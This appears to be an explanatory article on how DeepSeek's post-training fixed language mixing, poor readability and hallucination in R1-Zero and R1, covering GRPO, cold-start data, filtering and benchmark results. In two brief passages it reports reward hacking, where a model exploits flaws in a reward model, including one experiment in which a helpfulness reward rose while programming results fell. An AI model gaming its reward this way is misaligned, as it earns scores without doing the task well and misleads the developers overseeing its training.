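# How DeepSeek corrected the quirks of R1-Zero and R1 in later releases

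## The models, their training and the faults in question

DeepSeek, an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, develops large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text how to continue a piece of writing. It publishes the weights of its main models, the numerical values that a model acquires in training, so that outsiders can run and test the models. In January 2025 the company released two models for problems that take many steps, such as competition mathematics and programming. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned by trial and error alone. It solved hard problems, but it mixed English with Chinese and its written reasoning was hard to read. With DeepSeek-R1 the company tried to keep the ability and remove those faults. However, when R1 summarised a document, it tended to add details that were not in it. In May 2025 DeepSeek released an update, R1-0528,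 which it claimed hallucinated much less.

Developers often correct faults like these between model versions without explaining how. DeepSeek explained some of its corrections in detail and others hardly at all.

### Releases and documents

The dates below come from DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), in which the company records changes to the models it offers to software developers.

| Date | Release | What it is |
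|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | Model for general conversation |
| 20 January 2025 | R1-Zero and R1 | Reasoning models |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | Update of V3 |
| 28 May 2025 | R1-0528 | Update of R1 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | One model for conversation and reasoning |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Update of V3.1 |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Experimental forerunner of V3.2 |
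| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | Successor to V3.1 |
| 24 April 2026 | V4 | Preview of two models, Pro and Flash; final versions in July and August |
| 10 September 2026 | V4.1-Flash | First model of a new design; updated on 17 October |

A four-digit suffix on a model's name gives the month and day of an update. Until the summer of 2025, DeepSeek kept two lines, the V models for conversation and the R models for reasoning. V3.1 merged them into a single model with a "thinking mode" that the user can switch on or off, and no separate R model has followed. Developers accessed the reasoning model under the name deepseek-reasoner, which referred to seven different models in succession between January 2025 and July 2026. Readers therefore need the date of a test result published under that name to know which model produced it.

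R1-Zero and R1 are the best documented of these models. DeepSeek described both in a preprint in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a longer account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in *Nature* on 17 September 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* calls the *Nature* paper the first peer-reviewed study of R1. The DeepSeek-AI Team's supplement to that paper (2025) contains much of the detail on how DeepSeek made its corrections. It covers the preparation of the training examples and an experiment on the loss in performance from keeping the model to one language. DeepSeek revised the preprint in January 2026, and its appendices now contain much the same material.

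Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said that "DeepSeek basically showed its hand", according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. That is fair as far as the methods go, but DeepSeek's own researchers wrote the paper and made the measurements in it.

R1-0528 is much less well documented. The record is mainly a model card, which is the description a developer posts next to a model's weights, and a change log entry that covers the claim about hallucination in a single line. V3.1 and Terminus also have model cards, and DeepSeek's *Transparency* page offers both technical reports and model cards for V3.2 and V4.

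### Which models share a base

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of a word) in a huge amount of text. The result is called a base model. It can continue a text fluently, but it has not yet been trained to answer questions and may well follow one with another question. All later training is called post-training.

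V3, R1-Zero and R1 share a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. According to the supplement, the model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. It has 671 billion parameters (weights) and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

R1-0528 kept this base. Alibaba Cloud's *DeepSeek-R1-0528*, a Chinese-language guide to the release, states that DeepSeek changed only the post-training. Global Neighbours' *DeepSeek Unveils Major Upgrade to Match Rivals Like ChatGPT* also describes the same base, with substantially more computing power used for post-training. So if R1 and R1-0528 behave differently under the same test conditions, the later training is the cause. Neither account describes that training in enough detail to identify a more specific cause.

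According to the V3.1 model card, DeepSeek made V3.1-Base by training the original V3 base further on long documents, with 630 billion tokens in a first phase and 209 billion in a second. Together that is less than 6% of the text used in the original pre-training, so the two bases are closely related. Even so, a fault that appeared in V3.1 could come from the new base, the new post-training or both. The comparison between V3.1 and Terminus is less ambiguous, because DeepSeek lists V3.1-Base as the base of Terminus too. V4.1-Flash differs much more. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, says it has a new architecture and was trained on images and text together from the start of pre-training.

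### How post-training shapes a model

Before answering, R1-Zero and R1 write a chain of thought in which they work through the problem. A pair of tags separates it from the answer, and users can read it. DeepSeek used two methods to shape the chain of thought.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers to a set of questions. Each adjustment makes the model slightly more likely to give the example answer to a question. The model picks up whatever the examples have in common, including their language, tone and layout, so fine-tuning can teach style directly. However, DeepSeek argues in the supplement that answers written by people often leave out the checking and second thoughts that a model needs to learn for reasoning, and that imitation may keep it from finding better strategies.

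In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of imitating supplied text. A scoring rule gives each answer a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. This works well for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result.

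DeepSeek's algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question the model writes a group of *G* answers (16 in the training of R1-Zero), and answer *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages, which express how much better or worse each answer did than its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)

The mean is the group's average reward, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around that average. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage rises to about +3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect than a common one. Training raises the probability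 of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others.

When all 16 answers earn the same reward, no answer stands out, so the model learns nothing from the question. Kambhampati points out in Science News that the method therefore depends on a base model that already guesses correctly some of the time. V3-Base could do this because, according to the supplement, its pre-training text included a large amount of mathematics and code.

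An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, usually uses a second model of about the same size to predict the final reward from a partial answer. That prediction is difficult when the reasoning may reverse itself halfway through. GRPO does not need it, because it compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

GRPO also slows the model's change during training by limiting the effect of any large shift in probability within one update and by penalising distance from a reference copy of the model. However, DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps of R1-Zero's 10,400-step run. The penalty therefore kept the model close to its recent versions but tied it only loosely to the base model, so its output could drift far from ordinary written prose.

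As Kambhampati notes, the formula credits every token in a successful response, including those in detours and dead ends. R1-Zero's rewards covered only the correctness of the answer and the required layout, so a solution that switched from English to Chinese and back could score as well as one written in a single language.

R1's training alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3-Base on cold-start data, a few thousand readable worked examples, to produce Dev1. A round of reinforcement learning produced Dev2. More fine-tuning, on a larger collection that also included writing and other general tasks, produced Dev3, and a last round of reinforcement learning turned Dev3 into R1. Guo and colleagues tested the model at every stage, so their results show roughly where an ability improved or declined.

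### Language mixing, unreadable reasoning and hallucination

Language mixing means using more than one language in a single response, or reasoning in a language other than the question's. R1-Zero sometimes combined English and Chinese within one chain of thought. Reasoning entirely in English about a question asked in Spanish also counts, even if the English is clear.

Unreadable reasoning is a separate fault from language mixing, although DeepSeek usually names the two together. A chain of thought in a single language can be hard to follow, and a bilingual reader may have no trouble with a well-ordered one that mixes two. Language mixing is also easier to measure, because a program can count the words in each language, whereas readability depends on who is reading and why. A correction based on that count may not make the reasoning any clearer.

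Hallucination usually means that a model makes up claims that are false or that it has no basis for. The term covers at least two kinds of failure.

An unfaithful summary states something that its source text does not support. For example, an article reports that a museum reopened in May, and the summary adds that it did so "after a two-year restoration", which the article never mentions. The addition is unfaithful even if the restoration took place, because a summary's faithfulness depends only on what its source supports.

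A factual error from memory occurs when the model has no source text, for example when it gives 1899 instead of 1889 as the year the Eiffel Tower opened. The test is whether the answer matches real-world facts. The error lies in what the model retained from its training or in its failure to indicate that it lacks the answer.

A model can make fewer false statements from memory without getting better at summarizing a supplied text, or the reverse. Guo and colleagues' results for R1's training stages include a related case. Between R1-Zero and Dev1, the share of correct answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions answered from memory, fell from 30.3% to 17.8%. The score on DROP, a test of questions about a supplied passage, rose slightly from 89.1 to 89.8. DROP does not test summaries, and a low SimpleQA score can reflect refusals as well as false statements, but the figures show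 that recall can deteriorate while the use of a supplied text holds steady.

The SimpleQA scores for R1 and R1-0528 measure different abilities. R1 answered 30.1% of the questions correctly from memory. DeepSeek's V3.1 model card gives R1-0528 a score of 92.3%, but in that test the model could search the web. A model with search mostly has to find and read the right page, so its score is weak evidence of how often it would be wrong without search.

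## R1-Zero: mixed languages and hard-to-read reasoning

DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers and gave it almost no guidance on how to reason or how to write out its reasoning. The company wanted to see which strategies a model would develop without examples to copy.

### What the training rewarded

DeepSeek placed each training question in a short template, which it printed in its preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The template describes a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant reasons about it before answering, with one pair of tags around the reasoning and another around the answer. The user's question follows, and the model continues from there. The template contains nothing about language, length or clarity. DeepSeek said it required only this structure so that it could observe how the model developed. It did not, for example, ask for reflection or recommend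 any way of solving problems.

The reward had two parts, which DeepSeek added together with equal weight:

*r* = *r*(accuracy) + *r*(format)

For a mathematics problem, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, so that a program could compare it with the correct answer. A match earned 1 and anything else earned 0. Code had to pass a series of test cases, and in multiple-choice science questions only the chosen option counted. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning between the tags.

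Suppose that the format reward is also worth 1 point. Four possible responses to a geometry question in Chinese would then score as follows:

| Response | Accuracy | Format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, all in Chinese, correct | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Confusing, switches between Chinese and English, correct | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Clear, all in Chinese, wrong because of a slip in arithmetic | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear, all in Chinese, correct, but without the tags | 1 | 0 | 1 |

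The format reward soon stops affecting training. Once the model uses the tags every time, all 16 answers to a question get the same format reward, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. After that, the answers' rewards differ only by correctness.

According to Guo and colleagues, the questions were all in Chinese or English and covered mathematics, programming, science and logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, where the written argument is the answer, because a program cannot easily check whether a proof is correct.

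DeepSeek would probably have needed a reward model, a second neural network that scores text, to reward clear writing. It decided against using one for R1-Zero because of reward hacking. Over a long training run, the model being trained can learn to exploit flaws in the reward model and get high rewards for poor answers. Retraining the reward model would also have used more computing power and complicated the process. Checking for mixed languages doesn't require a reward model, and DeepSeek added such a check when it trained R1.

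### Why the penalty for drift did not preserve the style

Training R1-Zero for 10,400 steps took about 198 hours on 512 H800 GPUs. GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model was the only part of the training that pulled R1-Zero back towards an earlier way of writing, and it did so very weakly.

For a single token, let ρ be the probability that the reference copy gives it, divided by the probability that the current model gives it. The penalty is then

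0.001 × (ρ − log ρ − 1)

The penalty is zero when the two models agree. If training has made a token twice as likely, ρ is 0.5 and the penalty is about 0.0002. Its effect on the next update depends on its slope. For a token that has become more likely, the downward pull is 0.001 × (1 − ρ), which is always less than 0.001. By comparison, in a group with four correct answers out of 16, each correct answer pushes its tokens up with a strength of about 1.73.

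A weak pull can add up over thousands of steps if it always points in the same direction. But the reference copy was replaced every 400 steps, which reset ρ to 1 and the penalty to zero, whatever the model's style had become by then. If switches into English became 20% more likely every 400 steps, they would be about six times as likely after 4,000 steps, but the penalty would never have reflected more than a 20% change.

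Guo and colleagues kept replacing the copy because a model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and they wanted to let it explore while keeping training stable. They also point out that the older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, applies its penalty at every token, so the total grows with the length of the response and may discourage long answers. GRPO handles the penalty differently, so R1-Zero was freer to write at length.

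### What the training achieved

On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9%. DeepSeek's original preprint gave the final figure as 71.0%. Human competitors averaged 37.8%. The gains were largest on hard problems. On MATH, a set of problems with five difficulty levels, accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to about 90%, while the three easiest levels reached 90% to 95% early on and stayed there.

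The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, as the model learned to recheck its steps and try other approaches. To measure this reflection, Guo and colleagues asked three experts for words that signal it and counted ten of them, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "but". The count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" hardly occurred at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. Some of the overall increase may come from the longer responses, which contain more of most words. The published list is entirely English, so the count is a poor measure of reflection in Chinese.

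DeepSeek published an excerpt from an intermediate version of R1-Zero that shows this habit. The model has to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. It squares both sides twice to get a fourth-degree equation, then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the original equation. In the preprint, DeepSeek called this an "aha moment" for its researchers too. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek later reduced the anthropomorphic language in its descriptions in response to peer review.

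The excerpt is all in English and fairly easy to follow, so it is a better example of what the training achieved than of what went wrong.

### The faults DeepSeek described

DeepSeek summarizes R1-Zero's faults as "poor readability, and language mixing", but describes several separate problems in its documents. R1-Zero's responses could lack the formatting that helps a reader find the answer. DeepSeek's model card also lists "endless repetition".

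Another problem was that R1-Zero's summary, DeepSeek's term for the text after the chain of thought, contained only the final answer. This is unsurprising given the template and the reward, since a bare number in the right place earned full marks. But it made the other faults worse, because anyone who wanted to know how the model had reached its answer had to read the chain of thought, with its detours and changes of language.

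Guo and colleagues also mention that R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid first-person pronouns, although it uses "I" in the excerpt, whereas R1 more often writes "I". This difference hardly affects legibility, since "we" is normal in mathematical writing. But DeepSeek believed that users find first-person reasoning more intuitive and engaging, so it changed the style when it rewrote some of R1-Zero's output as training examples for R1.

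Published examples of mixing are easier to find for other models. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, quote several from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba. In one, an English solution to a geometry problem refers to "the ratio of 相似 triangles". The Chinese word means "similar", so a reader who knows no Chinese would miss the term the step depends on. Elsewhere, the model worked in Chinese, ran into difficulty and switched to English.

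### Outside tests of R1-Zero

Hardly any companies hosted R1-Zero, so outsiders had less opportunity to test it than R1. ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, tested both models and published *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) nine days after their release. The benchmark consists of puzzles designed to be unfamiliar to the models that attempt them. R1-Zero solved 14% of the puzzles using about 11,000 tokens per puzzle, while R1 solved 15.8% using about 6,000.

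ARC Prize acknowledged that people online had confirmed the poor readability and language mixing that DeepSeek reported, but it found "little to no evidence of incoherence" in its own test. It concluded that a model does not need supervised fine-tuning to reason accurately and legibly in fields where answers are easy to check, but thought fine-tuning was necessary for reasoning across a wider range of subjects.

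The result helps balance DeepSeek's account, but the conclusion about legibility goes further than the evidence. ARC Prize did not explain how it judged coherence or how many responses it read. It also described the puzzles as similar to the mathematics and programming on which R1-Zero had trained, so the model was likely to do well on them. Finally, it argued that this kind of training can lead a model to develop its own specialised language, in which case reasoning that is legible at one point in training may become less so later.

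DeepSeek gave no rate of language mixing for R1-Zero, but Li and colleagues published one. They used MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, in both English and Chinese versions. A program removed formulas and other mathematical notation from each response and looked for places where the text changed from one language to the other. On the English problems, R1-Zero never mixed languages. These were the results on the Chinese ones:

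| Model | Responses with a switch | Average switches per problem | Share of text not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| R1 | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

R1-Zero switched languages in about one response in nine, not much more often than V3. The share of its text in another language was about ten times V3's, but still under 1%. Four answers of average length written entirely in English would be enough to produce that share, and the first column would miss them because it counts only responses that change language partway through.

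R1-Zero also switched less often than R1, which contradicts DeepSeek's account. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because they always took the model's most probable next token. Under that rule, a switch into English with a 40% probability never appears if another continuation is more likely. DeepSeek samples from the probabilities in its own tests, so less likely continuations sometimes appear. It warns that always taking the top token makes long responses more repetitive and the results less stable. The 10.9% rate comes from one set of mathematics problems under one setting, so R1-Zero may well have mixed languages more often in ordinary use.

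The two outside tests can be reconciled if ARC Prize gave its instructions in English, as seems likely. The rate of language mixing on English problems was zero, so little mixing would be expected in ARC Prize's test.

### Why the model mixed languages

DeepSeek attributes the language mixing to the base model, whose training text was mostly Chinese and English. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Guo and colleagues write only that this "might be the cause" when there is no reward for language consistency. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* drops the "might", and Science News presents the explanation as fact. The cautious wording fits the evidence better, since DeepSeek did not train a second R1-Zero on a base model with a different mix of languages.

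A bilingual base explains why the two languages were English and Chinese, but not why R1-Zero mixed them, because V3 has the same base and kept much more closely to one language. Li and colleagues point out that developers usually fine-tune a model on answers that stick to one language, then train it further on human preferences, which also favour such answers. R1-Zero went through neither stage, so nothing suppressed whatever mixing the base model already produced. This probably explains part of the difference between R1-Zero and V3.

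It is harder to establish whether the reward for correct answers also increased the mixing. A reward that ignores language does not by itself teach a model to mix. Suppose that four of 16 answers are correct, and that half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones mix languages. The two correct mixed answers strengthen the habit by 2 × 1.73, and the six wrong ones weaken it by 6 × 0.58, so the two effects cancel out. The reward strengthens mixing only if mixed answers are correct more often than unmixed ones, either because mixing helps or by chance.

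Li and colleagues found some evidence that mixing languages helps. When they prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from using English on Chinese versions of the MATH-500 problems, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. But the model did better on questions from China's college entrance examination when it had to stay in Chinese. Blocking a language may itself do some harm, because it forces the model away from the wording it would otherwise use.

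Li and colleagues also followed a small model, Tina-Open-RS1, through training with GRPO. At the start, 25% of its responses to English problems mixed languages. The share rose to 73% after 800 steps and 100% after 1,800. Up to step 800, the mixed responses scored higher on average, so GRPO would have reinforced them. At step 1,200, responses in one language scored higher, 0.61 against 0.56, but mixing kept increasing, so better scores cannot explain the whole increase. The sample may also have been small, since every percentage is a whole multiple of 1/64. R1-Zero did not mix languages on English problems at all, so these results may not apply to it. Li and colleagues claim that this type of training promotes mixing, but they call the claim preliminary.

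Outcome-based training may also favour one language over another. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) describes multilingual models that stopped reasoning in less common languages during GRPO training and drifted back to the dominant language of their pre-training. In the MATH-500 test, R1-Zero likewise switched languages only on Chinese problems. The template, which DeepSeek published in English, may have contributed. If DeepSeek used the same wording for every question, Chinese problems always followed an English introduction.

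## The first correction: rewritten examples and filtered training data

R1-Zero learned without any examples to imitate, but DeepSeek reintroduced them for R1. The company had R1-Zero write solutions, discarded those that were wrong or hard to read, rewrote the rest and fine-tuned a model on the result. Later it did much the same with a larger set of about 800,000 examples.

Both times, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base. It never corrected R1-Zero's weights, and the published R1-Zero still has its faults. The only thing R1 took from R1-Zero was text, which DeepSeek could edit before training on it.

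In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Guo and colleagues call the motive for the cold-start data "primarily product-driven", with a focus on user experience. The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* also gives a technical reason. Reinforcement learning directly from a base model is unstable at first, and DeepSeek hoped to avoid this by starting from a model that could already write long chains of thought.

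### How DeepSeek made the cold-start data

In January, DeepSeek listed several methods it had explored, including giving a model a long chain of thought as an example, asking models directly to write detailed answers and check them, collecting readable output from R1-Zero, and having people edit the results. The supplement, published eight months later, describes the procedure in more detail.

DeepSeek gathered thousands of varied reasoning problems and had R1-Zero answer each one several times at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely token. If a token has probability *p*ᵢ at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature *T* is

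*p*ᵢ(*T*) = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

At a temperature of 1.0, the model's own probabilities apply unchanged. If a switch into English has a 20% probability at that setting and the only alternative has 80%, the probability of the switch drops to about 9% at 0.6, the temperature DeepSeek uses for its benchmark tests. The higher setting gives more varied solutions to choose from. It probably also gives more solutions that mix languages, but DeepSeek had several attempts at each problem and could discard those.

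A response then had to have a correct final answer and be readable. For mathematics, DeepSeek checked answers with SymPy, a program that manipulates algebraic expressions, so that 2*x* + 2 would match a reference answer of 2(*x* + 1). It checked readability with rules for detecting repetition and mixed languages.

V3 then rewrote what was left. Its instructions included the sentence "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question." This instruction and the earlier filter for mixed languages can catch different cases. If R1-Zero answered a Chinese question with reasoning entirely in English, a filter that looks for switches within the text would miss it.

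DeepSeek also had V3 write a proper solution to follow the chain of thought, because R1-Zero had given only the final answer there. V3 was instructed to use the question's language, show the key steps, avoid colloquial phrasing, add no reasoning missing from the original, and not solve the problem itself. Otherwise V3 might have written a correct solution that had little to do with the chain of thought above it, and a model trained to imitate such pairs could learn to give answers that do not follow from its reasoning.

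The conversational tone came from human annotators, who rewrote some of the chains of thought as if someone were talking through the problem. DeepSeek used these versions as examples in a prompt for a language model, which rewrote more chains of thought in the same style, and people checked all of the output. DeepSeek wanted each chain of thought to be in the first person, starting with what the problem required, followed by detailed reasoning and a check of the result. Guo and colleagues describe this work separately from V3's translation and tidying, and it is unclear how the two were related.

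For easy problems such as 1 + 1, DeepSeek used V3 to write the examples, without R1-Zero. It gave V3 a few short sample answers to follow, including one for 5 + 4 with a three-sentence chain of thought. The resulting examples may have helped to keep R1 brief on trivial questions, since R1 uses fewer than 100 tokens on 1 + 1, although Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it still overthinks some simple problems.

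For programming, DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from the competition site Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. It needed test cases to check that the code in its examples was correct, but neither site publishes the ones it uses, so an older DeepSeek model, V2.5, wrote programs to generate test inputs. DeepSeek then dropped any test that known correct solutions failed, and from the rest chose tests that exposed errors in solutions known to be wrong.

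The source of the examples was also disputed. According to media reports in January 2025, OpenAI researchers thought that DeepSeek had trained R1 on output from OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its base model had been trained on any AI-generated text already on the web. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face and one of the referees, could not be completely sure, but he thought other laboratories' replications showed that DeepSeek's method probably worked well enough without such copying. DeepSeek has released samples of its data but not the full training set, so outsiders cannot check where the examples came from or how well the filters worked.

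### Starting again from the base model

DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the cold-start data for two or three passes, which produced Dev1. A habit that R1-Zero had picked up in training could reach Dev1 only if it appeared in the examples. However, Dev1 had the same bilingual base model as R1-Zero, and a few thousand examples were not enough to prevent language mixing. When DeepSeek began reinforcement learning on Dev1, the chain of thought often mixed languages again, especially when the training questions came in several languages. DeepSeek responded with the language-consistency reward, its second correction.

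That round of reinforcement learning produced Dev2. DeepSeek then used Dev2 as it had used R1-Zero, as a writer of training examples, and went back to V3-Base once more to make Dev3. The five models therefore come from three separate starts:

| Start from V3-Base | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reinforcement learning → R1-Zero | None |
| 2 | Fine-tuning on cold-start data → Dev1 | Reinforcement learning → Dev2 |
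| 3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples → Dev3 | Reinforcement learning → R1 |

The finished R1's weights went through only the last round of reinforcement learning, which had 1,700 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. The earlier rounds influenced R1 mostly through imitation.

Making the examples took only 5,000 GPU hours, according to Guo and colleagues, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero and 41,000 for R1. At their assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, that is $10,000 of the $294,000 total, not counting the annotators' pay. But the procedure could not have started without R1-Zero, which accounts for more than two thirds of that total.

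### The 800,000 examples

About 600,000 of the new examples were reasoning problems. DeepSeek had Dev2 answer each problem several times and kept only correct answers, a method known as rejection sampling. This time it included problems that a simple program could not mark. For some of these, V3 judged whether the answer was correct by comparing it with a reference solution. In the published sample of V3's instructions, DeepSeek told it to consider the reasoning as well as the conclusion, whereas the rewards for R1-Zero were never based on the reasoning.

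DeepSeek also removed any chain of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, because Dev2's output was "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read". Dev2 had already learned from the cold-start data and trained with the language-consistency reward, so by DeepSeek's own account, those two measures had not fully solved language mixing or poor readability.

This kind of filter can still work well, because if none of the 600,000 chains of thought mixes languages, the model learns from each one to continue in the same language. But the filter doesn't penalise the model for switching languages in its own output, so it gives less protection once reinforcement learning begins.

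Filtering also favours problems that the model can already solve clearly. Suppose that Dev2 answers a hard problem correctly 10% of the time and that half of its correct answers are readable. After 16 attempts, there is a 44% chance that it has produced no usable answer and the problem is dropped. For an easy problem that Dev2 gets right 90% of the time, the chance is less than 0.01%. DeepSeek does not give the real number of attempts or the share of answers that failed the readability checks, but any such procedure has this bias.

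The other 200,000 or so examples covered writing, factual questions, translation, questions about the model itself and some software engineering. DeepSeek reused some of V3's fine-tuning data. For some tasks, it had V3 write a chain of thought before answering, with short paragraphs, a conversational tone and no technical formatting. DeepSeek also had V3 consider who the user was and what they might need beyond their request. Annotators checked the results. Greetings such as "hello" got no chain of thought.

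Guo and colleagues give the exact composition of the collection:

| Subject | Examples | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Programming | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 |

General tasks make up 22% of the examples but only about 6% of the text, because their answers are much shorter. Nearly all the examples are single exchanges, which Guo and colleagues warn may limit R1 in longer conversations. The mathematical and general questions are mainly in Chinese and English, so R1 learned little from them about staying in other languages, such as Spanish.

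One of the published mathematics examples illustrates the style. In the problem, *S*ₙ is the smallest possible value of a certain sum of square roots, and the task is to find the one positive integer *n* that makes *S*ₙ an integer. The chain of thought begins "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem". The model compares the sum to the length of a path made of straight segments, then uses calculus to find that *S*ₙ = √(*n*⁴ + 289) and works out that *n* must be 12. The text is entirely in English, in short paragraphs, and a reader who knows the mathematics can follow it. A much shorter solution follows the closing tag, without the hesitation and with "we" instead of "I".

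The programming example still has a few lines of Python in its chain of thought, without the markers that normally set off a code block. The filter apparently removed formatted blocks but not loose lines of code.

### What improved and what did not recover

Guo and colleagues tested every stage on 21 measures, eight of which are in the table. On AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, another language model picks the better of two answers. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad for high-school students, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and Aider-Polyglot tests practical programming.

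| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
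| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |

IF-Eval gives a model instructions that a program can check, such as a limit on the number of sentences. R1-Zero scored 46.6 and Dev1 scored 71.7, but both were trained from V3-Base, which scored 58.6. R1-Zero's training lowered its score by 12 points, and Dev1 did not go through that training. The cold-start data can account for the other 13 points or so between them. DeepSeek attributes R1's result on this test to instruction-following data in the last two stages. That fits the later rise from 72.0 to 83.3, but Dev1 already had about two thirds of R1's lead over R1-Zero. R1 still scored slightly below V3, which reached 86.1.

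Dev1 did much worse than R1-Zero in mathematics, scoring 59.0% on AIME compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the cold-start data. Here too, Dev1 had not lost an ability, because it was trained from V3-Base rather than from R1-Zero. V3-Base scored 15.6% at the start of R1-Zero's training, so a few thousand examples gave Dev1 about 70% of the improvement that R1-Zero made over 10,400 steps.

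Dev3's result supports the explanation based on dataset size. Dev3 was trained on 800,000 examples with no reinforcement learning of its own, yet it scored 78.1 on AIME, level with R1-Zero and four points above Dev2, which had generated the reasoning examples. Learning only from Dev2's correct answers may have helped. But size was not the only difference, since the reasoning examples came from Dev2 instead of R1-Zero and the subjects had changed too.

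On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, however, Dev1 scored higher than R1-Zero. The gain came mostly from medium problems, where the score rose from 58.8 to 73.3, and hard ones, where it rose from 17.1 to 23.2. R1-Zero already solved 98% of the easy problems, so it had no general difficulty writing a working program. DeepSeek does not explain why a small set of examples would set mathematics back but improve programming. The competition problems in the cold-start data, with their carefully selected tests, may be part of the reason.

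The finished R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on two tests. It scored 78.8 on CNMO, compared with R1-Zero's 88.1, and 71.5 on GPQA Diamond, compared with 75.8. Guo and colleagues mark R1-Zero's result as statistically significant in both cases.

This was harder to see in January 2025, when DeepSeek reported an AIME score of 71.0 for R1-Zero, almost nine points below R1's, and no CNMO score. *DeepSeek-R1* said that a pattern designed with "human priors", meaning people's ideas of what good reasoning looks like, had led to better performance than R1-Zero's. The later figures weaken that claim, because R1's lead on AIME shrinks to 1.9 points and R1-Zero is well ahead on CNMO.

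### Why readability is not the only explanation

Making the reasoning readable may have caused part of the drop in CNMO and GPQA scores, but DeepSeek changed too much else at the same time for anyone to say how much.

One difference between R1-Zero's training and Dev2's was the limit on output length. For most of R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek limited each answer to 32,768 tokens. At about step 8,200 it doubled the limit to 65,536, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that answer length and performance both jumped. In the reinforcement learning that turned Dev1 into Dev2, the limit stayed at 32,768. Dev2 therefore never practised the longest solutions, and its output became the reasoning material for Dev3. A longer limit might have raised R1's scores without making its reasoning less readable.

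In the last 400 steps of R1's final training round, DeepSeek added rewards from models that scored helpfulness and safety. It stopped there because more steps with such rewards could lead to reward hacking. In one experiment, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces problems got worse. This stage probably did not cause the losses on CNMO and GPQA, because both scores were already low at Dev3 and rose slightly in the final round.

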